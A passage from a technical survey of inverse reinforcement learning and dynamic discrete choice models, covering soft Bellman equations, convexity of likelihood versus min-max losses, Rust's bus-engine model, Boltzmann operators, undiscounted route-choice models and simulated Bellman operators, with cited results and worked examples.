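Z is the cumulative feature advantage, the sum of the feature advantages over a trajectory. Cov is the covariance matrix of Z over trajectories generated by the soft-optimal policy for θ. Its diagonal entries are the variances for individual features, and its off-diagonal entries measure how the cumulative advantages of two features vary together. The factor 1/α appears because a demonstrator with a lower temperature responds more strongly to a given change in reward.

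Summing the formula for the derivative of log π over the steps of a trajectory shows that the trajectory's log-probability has gradient Z/α with respect to θ. The derivative of the average feature total E[G] is therefore E[G Zᵀ]/α. The total G is the sum of its mean, Z, and noise from the random transitions. The mean contributes nothing to E[G Zᵀ] because Z averages to zero, and the noise contributes nothing because it averages to zero whatever the demonstrator has done. The derivative is therefore E[Z Zᵀ]/α.

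By the same reasoning, advantages at different steps are uncorrelated, so Cov(Z) is the sum of the per-step covariances. With discounting, the term for step t has weight γᵗ, as in the curvature formula for V.

The distinction between Z and G matters. Suppose one feature counts snowy days in Madison. The total varies from year to year, but nothing Zurcher does to his engines affects it, so the feature advantage is zero and so is the curvature. We therefore can't infer from his record how much he minds snow. In the two-action example, Z is 1−p with probability p and −p with probability 1−p. Its variance is p(1−p), which gives the curvature p(1−p)/α for a single decision.

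### Convexity, and where the likelihood loses it

A loss is convex if its graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them. Any θ at which the gradient of a convex loss is zero is a global minimum. The min-max loss is convex in the reward because V is the maximum, over policies, of a linear function of the reward plus the policy's entropy, and the demonstrator's total is linear in the reward. If the reward is linear in θ, the loss is also convex in θ.

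The likelihood is not guaranteed to be convex, because each of its terms contains V(sₜ) minus the expected value of the next state, and a difference of convex functions need not be convex. Under deterministic transitions, the subtracted values cancel along the trajectory, which restores convexity. For random transitions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a counterexample with two steps, two states x and y, two actions a and b, and temperature 1. The demonstrator starts in x. Action a always leads to y, and b leads to x or y with equal probability. The first step has no reward. In the second step, action a earns θ_x in state x and θ_y in state y, and b earns nothing. The only recorded trajectory takes b in x, then a in y.

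| (θ_x, θ_y) | Min-max loss | Luck | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The negative log-likelihood is higher at the midpoint between the two candidates than at either one, while the min-max loss is lower there than at both. The rise in the negative log-likelihood comes entirely from the luck term. The demonstrator gambled and landed in y, and the luck term is largest for the reward that makes y most valuable relative to x.

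The problem also occurs with real data, not only in the extreme case of a single trajectory. Zeng and colleagues report that the undiscounted likelihood for one group of Zurcher's buses is not concave. Because a likelihood is maximised, its non-concavity corresponds to the non-convexity here.

Zeng and colleagues describe the luck term as an error in the likelihood caused by limited transition data, and they minimise the min-max loss instead. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour agree that the min-max loss is easier to optimise, but they expect the likelihood to make better use of each demonstration when the model is correct. Their reasoning is persuasive because the likelihood scores each action given the state in which it occurred, so lucky transitions add no noise to it, while the demonstrator's feature totals include the effects of all the luck in the demonstrations. It is an open question whether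 any method is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable under random transitions, even for small finite problems.

### Solving the model for every candidate reward

Smoothness determines how large a step a gradient method can safely take. If the gradient changes by at most L times the change in θ, a gradient descent step with step size 1/L is certain to lower the loss unless the gradient is zero. In the two-action example at γ = 0.9 and temperature 1, the curvature is at most 2.5, so the safe step size is 0.4. At temperature 0.01, the curvature reaches 250 and the safe step size falls to 0.004.

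Rust's method, the nested fixed point algorithm, has two loops. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for the current θ, and the outer loop uses the likelihood and its gradient to choose the next θ. Derivatives help in both. At the discount factor of 0.9999 that Rust used for Zurcher's monthly decisions, repeatedly applying the Bellman operation T takes about 46,000 rounds to reduce the error to 1% of its original size. Rust therefore switched to Newton's method partway through. At each step, Newton's method linearizes V − TV and solves a linear system with the matrix I − γP^π. Because the log-sum-exp is smooth, the error after each step near the solution is roughly proportional to the square of the error before it. The same matrix gives the derivative of V with respect to θ, so computing the gradient of the likelihood takes little extra work.

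Software can also compute that derivative by differentiating through the rounds of T one at a time. Near the solution, each round adds one more term of the series I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …, so stopping early truncates the gradient as well as the value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) includes a maximum-entropy baseline built on differentiable soft value iteration. The baseline was trained with a learning-rate schedule, a cap on the gradient's size and early stopping. At the paper's discount factor of 0.97, it takes 152 rounds of T to reduce an error to 1% of its initial size.

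By the envelope theorem, the gradient of the min-max loss can be computed without differentiating through the solution. Differentiating through the solution becomes necessary when the outer objective differs from the one the policy maximises, as in the two-party problem of Yang and colleagues. There, the second party's response has a first-order effect on the first party's objective, so the gradient of that objective must include the derivative of the policy, which involves the inverse of I − γP^π.

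### Updating the reward and the policy together

Solving the inner problem fully for each θ wastes computation when θ is about to change again, and it may be impossible in a large state space. Zeng and colleagues' algorithm uses a single loop. Each iteration estimates the Q of the current policy under the current reward and sets the new policy proportional to exp(Q). It then draws one trajectory from the record and one from the new policy, and moves θ in the direction of the difference between their feature totals (or, for a nonlinear reward, between their summed gradients of r_θ).

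The obvious danger is that the policy lags behind the reward, so that the feature comparison uses the wrong policy. Zeng and colleagues control the lag with the Lipschitz property of Q. Let e_k be the largest gap between the current policy's Q and the soft-optimal Q for θ_k, and let L_Q be the Lipschitz constant of Q in θ. Apart from errors in estimating Q,

e_k ≤ γ e_{k−1} + 2L_Q ‖θ_k − θ_{k−1}‖

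One policy update shrinks the gap by the factor γ. The change in the reward then shifts both the current Q and its target, each by at most L_Q times the change in θ. If γ = 0.9 and θ moves by at most d per iteration, the gap settles at or below 20L_Q d. Small reward steps therefore keep the policy close to the soft-optimal one.

The convergence proof also needs the gradient of the loss to be Lipschitz, so that the direction computed at one θ remains useful at the next. This requires a smooth V and a reward that is smooth in its parameters. With a step size proportional to K^(−1/2) over K iterations, the average squared gradient falls at the rate K^(−1/2), down to a floor set by the error in estimating Q. For a general reward, this guarantees only that the method reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat. For a linear reward, the loss is convex, so the method converges to the minimum,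 provided that the reward of one reference action in each state is known, which makes the minimum unique.

The Lipschitz constant of the gradient contains the square root of the number of state-action pairs, so the bound gets worse in the large state spaces for which Zeng and colleagues designed the algorithm. They acknowledge this and rely on experiments to show that the algorithm works there.

Zeng and colleagues tested it on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using five demonstrations per robot and averaging the results over five random seeds. The version with a reward that depends on both states and actions earned between 86% and 99% of the expert's reward and beat every baseline on four of the robots. On the fifth, a humanoid, it scored 5,282, while f-IRL, an earlier method that matches the states the expert visits, scored 5,400. It beat f-IRL by 0.6% to 6% on the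 other four, but they don't report how much the results varied between seeds. Behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state, scored 103 on a hopping robot where the expert scored 3,531.

A harder test of the reward itself is to train with it in a different setting. Zeng and colleagues inferred a reward from one demonstration by a four-legged robot, then used it to train a partly disabled version of the robot. That robot scored 188, compared with 156 using a reward from f-IRL and about −1 using one from IQ-Learn, a method that estimates Q directly. Training on the true reward gave a score of 320, so the best inferred reward reached 59% of that score.

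### Rewards from neural networks

A neural network breaks the assumptions of that analysis in two ways. The loss is no longer convex in θ, and the most common building block, the rectified linear unit max(0,x), has a kink. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, deal with both by making the network very wide. They consider a reward of the form

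r_θ(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ bⱼ max(0, θⱼ·x)

where x describes the state and action, m is the number of units, and each bⱼ is fixed at 1 or −1. Training starts from random weights. In a wide network each unit's weights need to move only slightly, so few units cross their kink, and the reward is almost a linear function of θ. The problem then resembles the linear one. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, the objective is concave in θ up to an error of order m^(−1/2), and from this they derive convergence to a global optimum as the width goes to infinity.

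They also drop the assumption that an accurate Q is available. A second network of the same kind learns Q from sampled transitions, and they include these learning steps in the analysis. In their nested algorithm, the k-th reward update follows k+2 updates of Q, and after K rounds the average error is of order K^(−1/4), plus a term that vanishes as network width grows. Their single-loop algorithm makes one Q update per reward update, with different step sizes for the two, and its error falls as K^(−1/8), so halving the error takes 256 times as many iterations.

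The single loop is meant to save computation, but these bounds do not show a saving. The nested algorithm needs on the order of ε^(−4) rounds to reach an error ε. The number of Q updates per round keeps growing, so the total number of updates is on the order of ε^(−8), the same as for the single loop.

The experiments also differ from the setting the theory assumes. The networks had two layers of 64 units, and the algorithm ran ten episodes of policy training between reward updates. With a single demonstration and three random seeds, it had the best score on three of four MuJoCo robots. On a walking robot, it scored 5,182, compared with 4,483 for f-IRL and 5,344 for the expert. On the hopping robot, IQ-Learn scored 3,546, a figure Zhang and colleagues took from the original IQ-Learn paper, and their own algorithm scored 3,263. The results show that the approach works with modest networks,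 but the near-linearity explanation applies to much wider ones.

### Inference without the inner solve

All of these methods search over rewards and find the policy that each reward implies. Two recent approaches start from the behaviour instead, and neither differentiates V with respect to the reward.

Van der Laan and colleagues begin with a solution that looks useless. At temperature 1, set the reward equal to log π(a|s), the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities. The exponentials of these rewards add up to 1 in every state, so V = 0 solves the soft Bellman equation and the soft-optimal policy is π itself. (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the same reward to show that fitting a policy directly by maximum likelihood is also a min-max problem.) Every other reward that explains the behaviour has the form

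r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

for some function V, by potential shaping. One more condition is enough to single out a reward. Suppose that one reference action a₀ has reward zero in every state. Putting a₀ into the formula gives

V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s′)|s,a₀]

This equation is linear in V because it no longer contains the log-sum-exp. Its solution is the value of always taking a₀ and receiving −log π(a₀|s) each time. In the two-action example, the first action is the reference, so V = −log(1−p)/(1−γ), and the formula for r gives θ = log(p/(1−p)) as before.

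The algorithm first trains a classifier to estimate π from the recorded states and actions. It then repeatedly fits a regression that predicts the right-hand side of the linear equation from the current state and action, using the previous estimate of V to compute that side. Discounting makes each round a contraction, so the number of rounds needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of observations. The algorithm works with any standard classification and regression methods and does not require computing a reward gradient.

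The method still depends heavily on the softmax model. It computes differences in Q from log-probabilities, which is possible only if every action has positive probability. For a hard-optimal demonstrator, the log-probability of an action never taken would be minus infinity. The error bounds also assume that log-probabilities are bounded and that every regression target belongs to the function class used in the regression. The second assumption is strong. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026) point out in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* that, in methods of this type, repeated regression can diverge without it, even with infinite data.

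Van der Laan and colleagues compared their method with the differentiable baseline on three gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves from square to square. Both methods received the true transition kernel, so the experiments do not test how well the regression works without it. The linear baseline could represent the rewards on the first two maps but not on the third. The table gives averages over 100 runs. The error is the root-mean-square error in the difference between each action's Q and the first action's Q.

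| Map | Method | Error in Q differences | Correlation with true differences | Divergence from demonstrator's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, linear reward | Baseline | 0.17 | 0.996 | 0.0057 |
| | Classification and regression | 0.13 | 0.992 | 0.0011 |
| 8×8, linear reward | Baseline | 0.27 | 0.981 | 0.0016 |
| | Classification and regression | 0.017 | 0.999 | 0.0000 |
| 8×8, nonlinear reward | Baseline | 0.83 | 0.561 | 0.029 |
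| | Classification and regression | 0.23 | 0.980 | 0.0011 |

The second map is the most informative, since the baseline could represent the true reward and still had sixteen times the error. The third mostly shows that a linear model cannot fit a nonlinear reward. In their text, van der Laan and colleagues give a correlation on the third map of 0.73 for their method and 0.83 for the baseline, which reverses the ranking in their table. In both the text and the table, the new method does better on policy divergence, and on the second map it also does better on the error in Q.

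Kang and colleagues also avoid solving the model for each reward, but they keep a loss to minimise. They adjust Q directly, at temperature 1, and minimise the expected value of

−log π_Q(a|s) + 1[a = a₀] · ( r(s,a₀) + γE[V_Q(s′)|s,a₀] − Q(s,a₀) )²

where π_Q is the softmax policy for Q, V_Q is the log-sum-exp of Q, and the factor 1[a = a₀] is 1 when the recorded action is the reference action and 0 otherwise. The first term fits the behaviour but does not change if one adds a constant to every Q in a state. The second fixes those constants by requiring the Bellman equation to hold for the reference action, whose reward is known. For Zurcher, that could be replacing the engine at a known price. Once Q is known, the Bellman equation gives the rewards of all the other actions. Minimising the first term alone is behavioural cloning, so imitation is the easier part of the problem.

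The record contains only one next state for each decision, so squaring the gap in the second term for that single state would add the variance of V_Q(s′) to the loss. Kang and colleagues therefore express the squared error as the result of a separate maximisation, and alternate gradient steps on this problem and the original one. They then don't need to estimate the transition probabilities, which is the main difficulty when there are very many states.

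Kang and colleagues use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition instead of convexity. Under this condition, the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the loss and its minimum. The loss can still be non-convex, but any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. They prove the condition for each of the two terms and also for their sum, since it does not automatically carry over to sums. The optimisation error falls as T^(−1/4) after T gradient steps, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. This guarantee does not require a linear reward. In simulations of the bus-engine problem, including a version with a very large state space, their method matched or outperformed existing methods.

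In their survey of methods, Kang and colleagues credit Rust's algorithm, too, with a guarantee of global optimality, but they don't class it as scalable, which they define as able to handle 20¹⁰ states. Given the ridge in the two-state counterexample, that guarantee can hold only if the outer search finds the global maximum of the likelihood. The only derivatives their own method needs are those of the log-sum-exp with respect to Q, which are the softmax probabilities.

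## What breaks when the fixed point has kinks, is not unique or does not exist?

The results so far depend on the log-sum-exp, the discount factor and the exact averages over next states in the soft Bellman equation. Many published models change one of these. Replacing the log-sum-exp with another operator can bring back kinks or allow several solutions for the same reward. Without a discount factor, there may be no solution. Replacing the exact averages with simulated ones adds kinks to a model that had none.

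### A hard maximum

At temperature zero, the min-max loss compares the best expected total under a reward r with what the demonstrator collected:

L(r) = max over π of E^π[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] − Ê[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ]

The expected total of each policy is linear in r, so L is convex and piecewise linear. If the demonstrator's average totals are those of some policy, the maximum can't be smaller than the amount subtracted from it, and therefore

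L(r) ≥ 0 = L(0) for every r

The zero reward always minimises the loss. (On a finite record with random transitions, luck can lift the demonstrator's totals above anything a policy achieves on average. L is then negative for some r, and because doubling r doubles L, the loss has no minimum.)

In the two-action example with γ = 0, if the demonstrator takes the second action 73 times in 100, the loss is max(0,θ) − 0.73θ. Its slope is −0.73 for θ < 0 and 0.27 for θ > 0, so the minimum is at the kink, θ = 0. Any other mixed record changes the slopes, but the minimum stays at θ = 0. If the demonstrator takes the second action all 100 times, the loss is at its minimum of zero for every θ ≥ 0. For the 73-in-100 record, the soft loss has its minimum at θ = 0.995α, which approaches zero as the temperature α falls.

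The likelihood is even less useful for finding θ. The hard-optimal policy jumps at θ = 0 and is constant on either side, so the likelihood has zero slope at every other θ and does not show which way to search. A mixed record has probability zero except at θ = 0, where the actions tie and the model does not specify how the demonstrator chooses.

Subgradient descent with suitably shrinking steps converges to the minimum of a convex loss even when the loss has kinks. A subgradient at a point is the slope of any line that touches the graph there and never rises above the graph. At θ = 0, every number from −0.73 to 0.27 is a subgradient. For a linear reward, the observer gets a subgradient by computing any hard-optimal policy, breaking ties arbitrarily, and subtracting the demonstrator's feature totals from that policy's. Here, however, the minimum is the zero reward, so the observer has to change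 the problem.

Zimmermann and Frejinger (2020), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, describe two ways to do so. One starts from a prior guess and finds the nearest costs that make the observed paths shortest. This suits seismology, where waves take the quickest path through the Earth's crust and geologists have rough estimates of the transmission times. The other, maximum margin planning, finds the smallest weights that make each demonstrated path better than every alternative by a set margin.

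The margin excludes the zero reward, but the observer then sets the size of the estimated preference by choosing the margin. Suppose that in the two-action example each recorded choice should beat the alternative by m, and that the loss is the average shortfall. With 73 choices in 100, the loss is m − 0.46θ for θ between −m and m, and 0.27(m + θ) above m, so the estimate is θ = m (ignoring a light penalty on the size of θ). With 51 choices in 100 it is also m, and with 49 it is −m. The method identifies the preferred action but not the strength of the preference. On the Pittsburgh taxi routes, Ziebart and colleagues found that this method's predicted route shared 75.3% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 78.8% for the maximum-entropy model.

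An observer who only wants a good policy can do without the reward. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, assume that the true reward is a weighted average of k known reward functions, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. They look for the policy that beats the demonstrator by the most under the least favourable weights. Expected reward is linear in the weights, so the least favourable case always puts all the weight on one of the k functions, and the problem becomes

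max over π of minᵢ [ Vⁱ(π) − Vⁱ(π_E) ]

where Vⁱ is the expected total under the i-th function and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. This is a linear programme whose unknowns are the discounted numbers of visits to each state-action pair. Choosing π = π_E gives zero, so the best value is never negative, and the resulting policy earns at least as much as the demonstrator whatever the true weights are, up to the error in estimating the demonstrator's totals. In their experiments a standard solver was up to a hundred times faster than earlier methods.

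Their condition on the weights rules out all-zero weights, but the reward can still be zero. An observer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad includes both the feature and its negative, and equal weights on the two cancel out. The guarantee still holds because it concerns only the policy.

### Softmax over hard-optimal values

A common compromise, often called Boltzmann rationality, is to solve the hard Bellman equation and then apply a softmax to the optimal values Q*. The demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)/α). This demonstrator sometimes chooses suboptimal actions, even though Q* values each action on the assumption that all later choices will be optimal.

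A road network with two junctions is enough to produce a kink. At the first junction a traveller can take a direct road to the destination or a road to the second junction, from which two more roads lead there. One of those two has reward θ, and every other road has reward 0. Let α be 1 and leave out discounting, since the trip takes at most two decisions. The probability of heading for the second junction is

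- 1/(1 + exp(−max(0,θ))) under Boltzmann rationality,
- (1 + exp(θ))/(2 + exp(θ)) under the soft Bellman equation.

The Boltzmann-rational probability is one half for every θ below zero, and from zero it rises with slope ¼. It is continuous but has a kink at θ = 0, where the later choice is tied. The soft-optimal probability is smooth and equals two thirds at θ = 0.

The two models therefore disagree even when all three routes are equally good. The soft model gives each route a probability of one third, while the Boltzmann-rational traveller takes the direct road half the time and each of the others a quarter. Ziebart and colleagues call this label bias and illustrate it with an example that has the same numbers. The Boltzmann model compares routes only at the junction where they part, so it gives too much probability to a route with few branches. On the taxi data, the average log-probability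 of a route was −7.91 under Boltzmann rationality and −6.85 under their own model.

The kink can also split the likelihood into two separate optima. Suppose that out of 100 travellers, 30 take the direct road, 28 take the road with reward θ and 42 take the other road from the second junction. The table gives the negative log-likelihood per traveller:

| θ | Softmax over hard-optimal values | Soft Bellman equation |
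|---|---|---|
| −0.41 | 1.164 | 1.094 |
| −0.25 | 1.166 | 1.092 |
| 0 | 1.178 | 1.099 |
| 0.31 | 1.158 | 1.126 |

Under Boltzmann rationality, the negative log-likelihood has minima at −0.41 and 0.31, with a kinked local maximum between them at zero. Most travellers at the second junction avoid the road with reward θ, which suggests that θ is negative. But 70 of the 100 travellers went to that junction, and in this model only a positive θ can make it attractive. A gradient method ends on the side of zero where it started. In the soft model, having two roads to choose from makes the junction more attractive in itself, and there is a single minimum at −0.25.

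Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, show that Q* is differentiable almost everywhere in the reward because it is Lipschitz. They use the usual derivative formula with a hard-optimal policy, except at ties, where Q* can have kinks and they use subgradients instead. Their method fits the softmax policy to the demonstrator's observed action frequencies, and it was more reliable and efficient than some earlier methods in two artificial test problems.

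This supplies a usable gradient but doesn't remove the second minimum, and smoothing alone doesn't remove it either. *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with differentiable approximations so that Q has a gradient everywhere, but it leaves finding an approximation that guarantees a global optimum for future work.

The practical effect can be small. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) fitted route preferences to 110 million trips on a road network of 200 million states. In the nine metropolitan areas used for comparison, the largest reward model exactly predicted 49.9% of driving routes under Boltzmann rationality, 50.1% under maximum entropy and 46.8% with a maximum-margin method.

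### The Boltzmann averaging operator

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator doesn't foresee their own mistakes. It seems natural to correct this by letting Q(s,a) be the expected reward when all later choices come from the same softmax. The value of a state is then the average of its Q values, weighted by the choice probabilities:

boltz(Q) = Σₐ Q(s,a) exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σₐ exp(βQ(s,a))

where β = 1/α is the inverse temperature. The log-sum-exp equals this average plus α times the entropy of the choice. Tang and Agrawal (2018), in *Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning*, relate the two operators to two ways of rewarding randomness. If the bonus covers only the entropy of the present choice, the values are fixed points of the Boltzmann average. If the agent also counts the entropy of its future choices, the log-sum-exp takes its place.

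Omitting the future bonus breaks the contraction argument, which needs an operator whose output never falls when an input rises. The Boltzmann average can fall, because raising the value of a worse action shifts probability towards it. With two actions, changing each input by at most 1 can change the average by up to 1.2, so the Bellman operator is guaranteed to be a contraction only if γ is below about 0.83.

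Above that, one reward can have several solutions. Suppose the demonstrator can stay, for a reward of 0.2, or leave, for a reward of 0, which ends the process. With γ = 0.98 and β = 1, three values satisfy the equation:

| Value of the state | Probability of staying | Average number of stays before leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.627 | 1.7 |
| 2.85 | 0.952 | 20 |
| 9.98 | 0.99995 | 21,500 |

Each solution is a self-fulfilling expectation. If the demonstrator expects to leave soon, staying is worth little, so they leave soon. Repeatedly applying the Bellman operation converges to the lowest or highest value, depending on the starting guess, and moves away from the middle one.

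The likelihood is then no longer a function of the reward. In this example there are three solutions whenever the reward for staying is between about 0.13 and 0.30. If a program raises the reward gradually and starts each calculation from the last solution, the probability of staying climbs to 0.80 and then jumps to almost 1 as the reward passes 0.30. If the program then lowers the reward in the same way, the probability stays above 0.99 until the reward falls to 0.13. The program can therefore compute two very different likelihoods for the same reward.

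Asadi and Littman (2017), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believed to be the first published example of two fixed points. Their decision process has two states, one terminal, and two actions, with γ = 0.98. It has two fixed points over a range of inverse temperatures, of which they examined β = 16.55 in detail. They ran SARSA, which updates its estimates of Q after every step of experience. The estimates never settled, because random updates kept moving them from one fixed point to the other. Even with exact updates, some steps led away from both fixed points, and progress between them was extremely slow.

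They recommend an operator they call mellowmax, which is the log-sum-exp minus the constant (log n)/β for n actions. Subtracting a constant does not affect the contraction argument. At the same parameter value of 16.55, the updates converged quickly to a single fixed point.

Switching to the log-sum-exp also changes the assumption about the demonstrator, and so changes the inferred reward. In the stay-or-leave example with a staying reward of 0.2, the only solution of the soft Bellman equation is V = 10.00, which gives a staying probability of 0.99995. The demonstrator in the first row of the table stays 62.7% of the time, and an observer who used the soft Bellman equation to explain that behavior would infer a staying reward of −0.45.

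### Rewards without a discount factor

Route-choice models usually have no discount factor, because a trip ends when the traveller arrives. They add up rewards over the whole trip, whereas the average-reward models of Alkır and colleagues measure reward per period. The smallest example has an exit worth 0 and a loop worth u, which leads back to the same choice. At temperature 1 the soft Bellman equation is

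V = log(1 + exp(u + V))

Taking exponentials gives exp(V) = 1 + exp(u)exp(V), and so

V = −log(1 − exp(u))

The same result follows from adding up the weights of all routes. A route that goes round the loop k times has weight exp(ku). The sum over k is finite only if u is below 0, and it then equals 1/(1 − exp(u)).

| u | V | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| −0.1 | 2.35 | 9.5 | 99.9 |
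| −0.01 | 4.61 | 99.5 | 10,000 |

The slope is the expected number of loops, which agrees with the general derivative formula. V is smooth on any range of negative u bounded away from zero, but no single Lipschitz constant or curvature bound holds for all negative u.

With two such loops, there are 2ᵏ routes with k loops, and the sum is finite only if 2exp(u) is below 1, so u must be below −log 2 = −0.693. At u = −0.5, V is still infinite even though every loop has a negative reward. Choosing at random between two equally good loops adds an entropy bonus of 0.693, which outweighs the reward of −0.5, so the traveller gains by never arriving. Negative rewards therefore do not guarantee that V is finite, as Ziebart and colleagues pointed out in 2008. By contrast, Zimmermann and Frejinger note that the corresponding shortest-path problem is well defined as long as no cycle has a negative total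 cost.

For a general network, let M be the matrix with entries exp(r(k,a)/α) for each road from place k to place a, leaving out the destination. The soft Bellman equation is linear in z = exp(V/α):

z = Mz + b

where b contains the weights of the roads that lead straight to the destination. If every place can reach the destination, a finite positive solution exists exactly when the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. In the examples it is exp(u) for one loop and 2exp(u) for two. Oyama (2023), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, cites a simpler sufficient condition proved by Mai and Frejinger: if every row of M adds up to less than 1, the Bellman operation is a contraction.

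When the condition fails, applying the Bellman operation repeatedly sends V to infinity. Solving the linear system directly may still return numbers, but some of them are not positive. With one loop and u = 0.1, for example, the solution is z = −9.5, which has no real logarithm.

The search for a best fit can fail even when a finite one exists. If travellers in the one-loop example go round 20 times on average, the loss is V − 20u, which is smallest at u = −0.049. At u = −1 the gradient is −19.4, so a step size of just 0.052 moves u past zero, where the loss is infinite. The Google researchers observed large spikes in the loss when rewards came close to zero, and managed these by choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules carefully. They also proved that, for linear rewards, the set of parameters with a finite loss is convex, so every point on the straight line between two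 such parameter settings also has a finite loss.

Ziebart and colleagues wrote that the best-fitting weights must give a finite sum if every demonstrated route reaches its destination. This holds only if the features can limit how long travellers circulate. Tran, Mai and Ha (2025), in *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models*, construct a network where no parameter value gives a finite solution. From the starting point, the traveller can make a round trip to either of two neighbouring places. The only adjustable feature raises the value of one round trip by w and lowers the value of the other by w. A finite solution requires exp(w) + exp(−w) < 1, but the left-hand side is never below 2.

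Where workable parameters do exist, their convex programme keeps the search among them. It treats the values V as unknowns alongside θ and replaces each Bellman equation with the inequality

V(s) ≥ log Σ exp(r_θ(s,s′) + V(s′))

Each trip's log-likelihood contains −V at the trip's starting point, so unnecessarily high values worsen the fit. If every place is reachable from the observed starting points, the inequalities hold as equalities at the optimum. On deterministic networks the negative log-likelihood is already convex in θ wherever it is finite, so the method's main benefit is that the solver never evaluates an invalid likelihood. In the reported experiments, the method matched the accuracy of the nested fixed point algorithm and was often about ten times faster on problems of moderate size.

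Other remedies change the model. Researchers usually include only attributes that travellers dislike, such as travel time, and add a large fixed penalty for U-turns. Oyama describes these measures as ad hoc. They make divergence less likely but do not rule it out, and they prevent researchers from measuring whether pedestrians like trees. A discount factor guarantees a solution, but Oyama considers heavy discounting implausible on ordinary road networks.

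Oyama instead limits the number of decisions in a trip to T. Each state pairs a place with a decision number, and the model allows a place only if the traveller can still reach the destination in the decisions that remain. Every trip therefore ends, and the values can be computed backwards from the destination, whatever the rewards are. In simulations, this version recovered the true parameters from every starting point, while the unrestricted model produced invalid values during the search. With data on pedestrians in a city centre, the restricted model estimated a positive effect of street greenery and predicted routes better than the unrestricted one.

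The choice of T can greatly affect the estimates. If travellers in the one-loop example go round 9.5 times on average, the unrestricted model gives u = −0.1. If the observer caps the number of loops at 20, the estimate is −0.014, because the cap accounts for most of the exits. With the same cap, an average above 10 would give a positive estimate.

A cap on the number of decisions treats a short street and a long motorway alike. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (Tran, Mai and Hoang, 2025) instead caps an accumulated cost, such as battery charge used or minutes of bicycle rental. The roads open to a traveller then depend on the route taken so far. For example, someone who has used most of the battery on a detour can't take the longer road out of a junction. Adding the accumulated cost to the state makes the process Markov again. If costs are positive and discrete, the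 accumulated cost rises with every step, so the enlarged network has no cycles and the solution is unique.

Observed data can contradict any model that excludes routes. *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data* (2026) points out that when a model can predict zero traffic on some roads, the likelihood is zero if even one observed route uses a road with no predicted traffic. The same happens if an observed trip exceeds the cap.

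The Google researchers' algorithm applies the soft Bellman equation for H steps and assumes the shortest path from there on, so trips can still be any length. H = 0 gives maximum margin planning, H = 1 gives Boltzmann rationality and an unlimited H gives the maximum-entropy model. For any finite H the values can't diverge, although kinks can return where the remaining shortest paths are tied. H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy model. In the comparison above, their algorithm predicted 50.3% of driving routes exactly.

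### Simulated Bellman operators

Economists often use models in which the average over shocks or next states has no formula, so they replace it with an average over N random draws. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Solving Dynamic Discrete Choice Models Using Smoothing and Sieve Methods* that the resulting solutions are generally not differentiable in the parameters, even if the exact solution is. With continuous shocks, the exact average removes the kinks of the maximum, as under Norets's conditions, but the average over N draws is a finite sum of kinked functions and still has kinks.

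The two-action example with Rust's shocks shows how this affects the likelihood. Suppose we didn't know the softmax formula and drew 100 pairs of shocks, keeping the same draws for every θ. The simulated value is the average of 100 maxima, a piecewise linear function of θ with up to 100 kinks. Its slope is the share of draws in which the second action wins, which is also the simulated choice probability. That probability moves in jumps of 0.01, so the simulated likelihood is a step function whose gradient is zero wherever it exists. At θ = −5 the true probability of the second action is 0.0067, and there is a 51% chance that it wins in none of the 100 draws. A single such choice in the record would then make the simulated likelihood zero. (Fresh draws for every θ would be worse, because the simulated value would jump as well.)

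Kristensen and colleagues replace the maximum inside the simulated average with a log-sum-exp at a small temperature λ. This makes the fixed point smooth in the parameters, and standard gradient-based solvers work again. It also biases V upward, because the log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum and the excess can accumulate over periods. With n actions, V can be too high by up to λ log n/(1−γ).

In the two-action example, the smoothing bias is much smaller than the simulation noise. With λ = 0.1, smoothing has about the same average effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.005. At θ = 1 this changes the choice probability by 0.001, while the standard error from 100 draws is 0.044. Making λ much smaller would remove little error and bring back the steps.

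Smoothness also allowed Kristensen and colleagues to expand the simulated solution around the exact one and prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and is approximately normally distributed. Researchers can therefore put confidence intervals around a simulated value function. Kristensen and colleagues tested two ways of solving the smoothed equation on Rust's engine-replacement model. Approximating the value function with a limited set of basis functions, such as polynomials, was faster and usually more accurate than solving for its values at the simulated states. The variance of the simulated-state method also rose sharply with the number of state variables.

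The maximum-entropy model needs this repair only if the observer simulates the shocks. The log-sum-exp averages over Rust's shocks exactly, so an observer who simulates only the next states still has a smooth Bellman operator.

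## Which rewards can be recovered from softmax behaviour?

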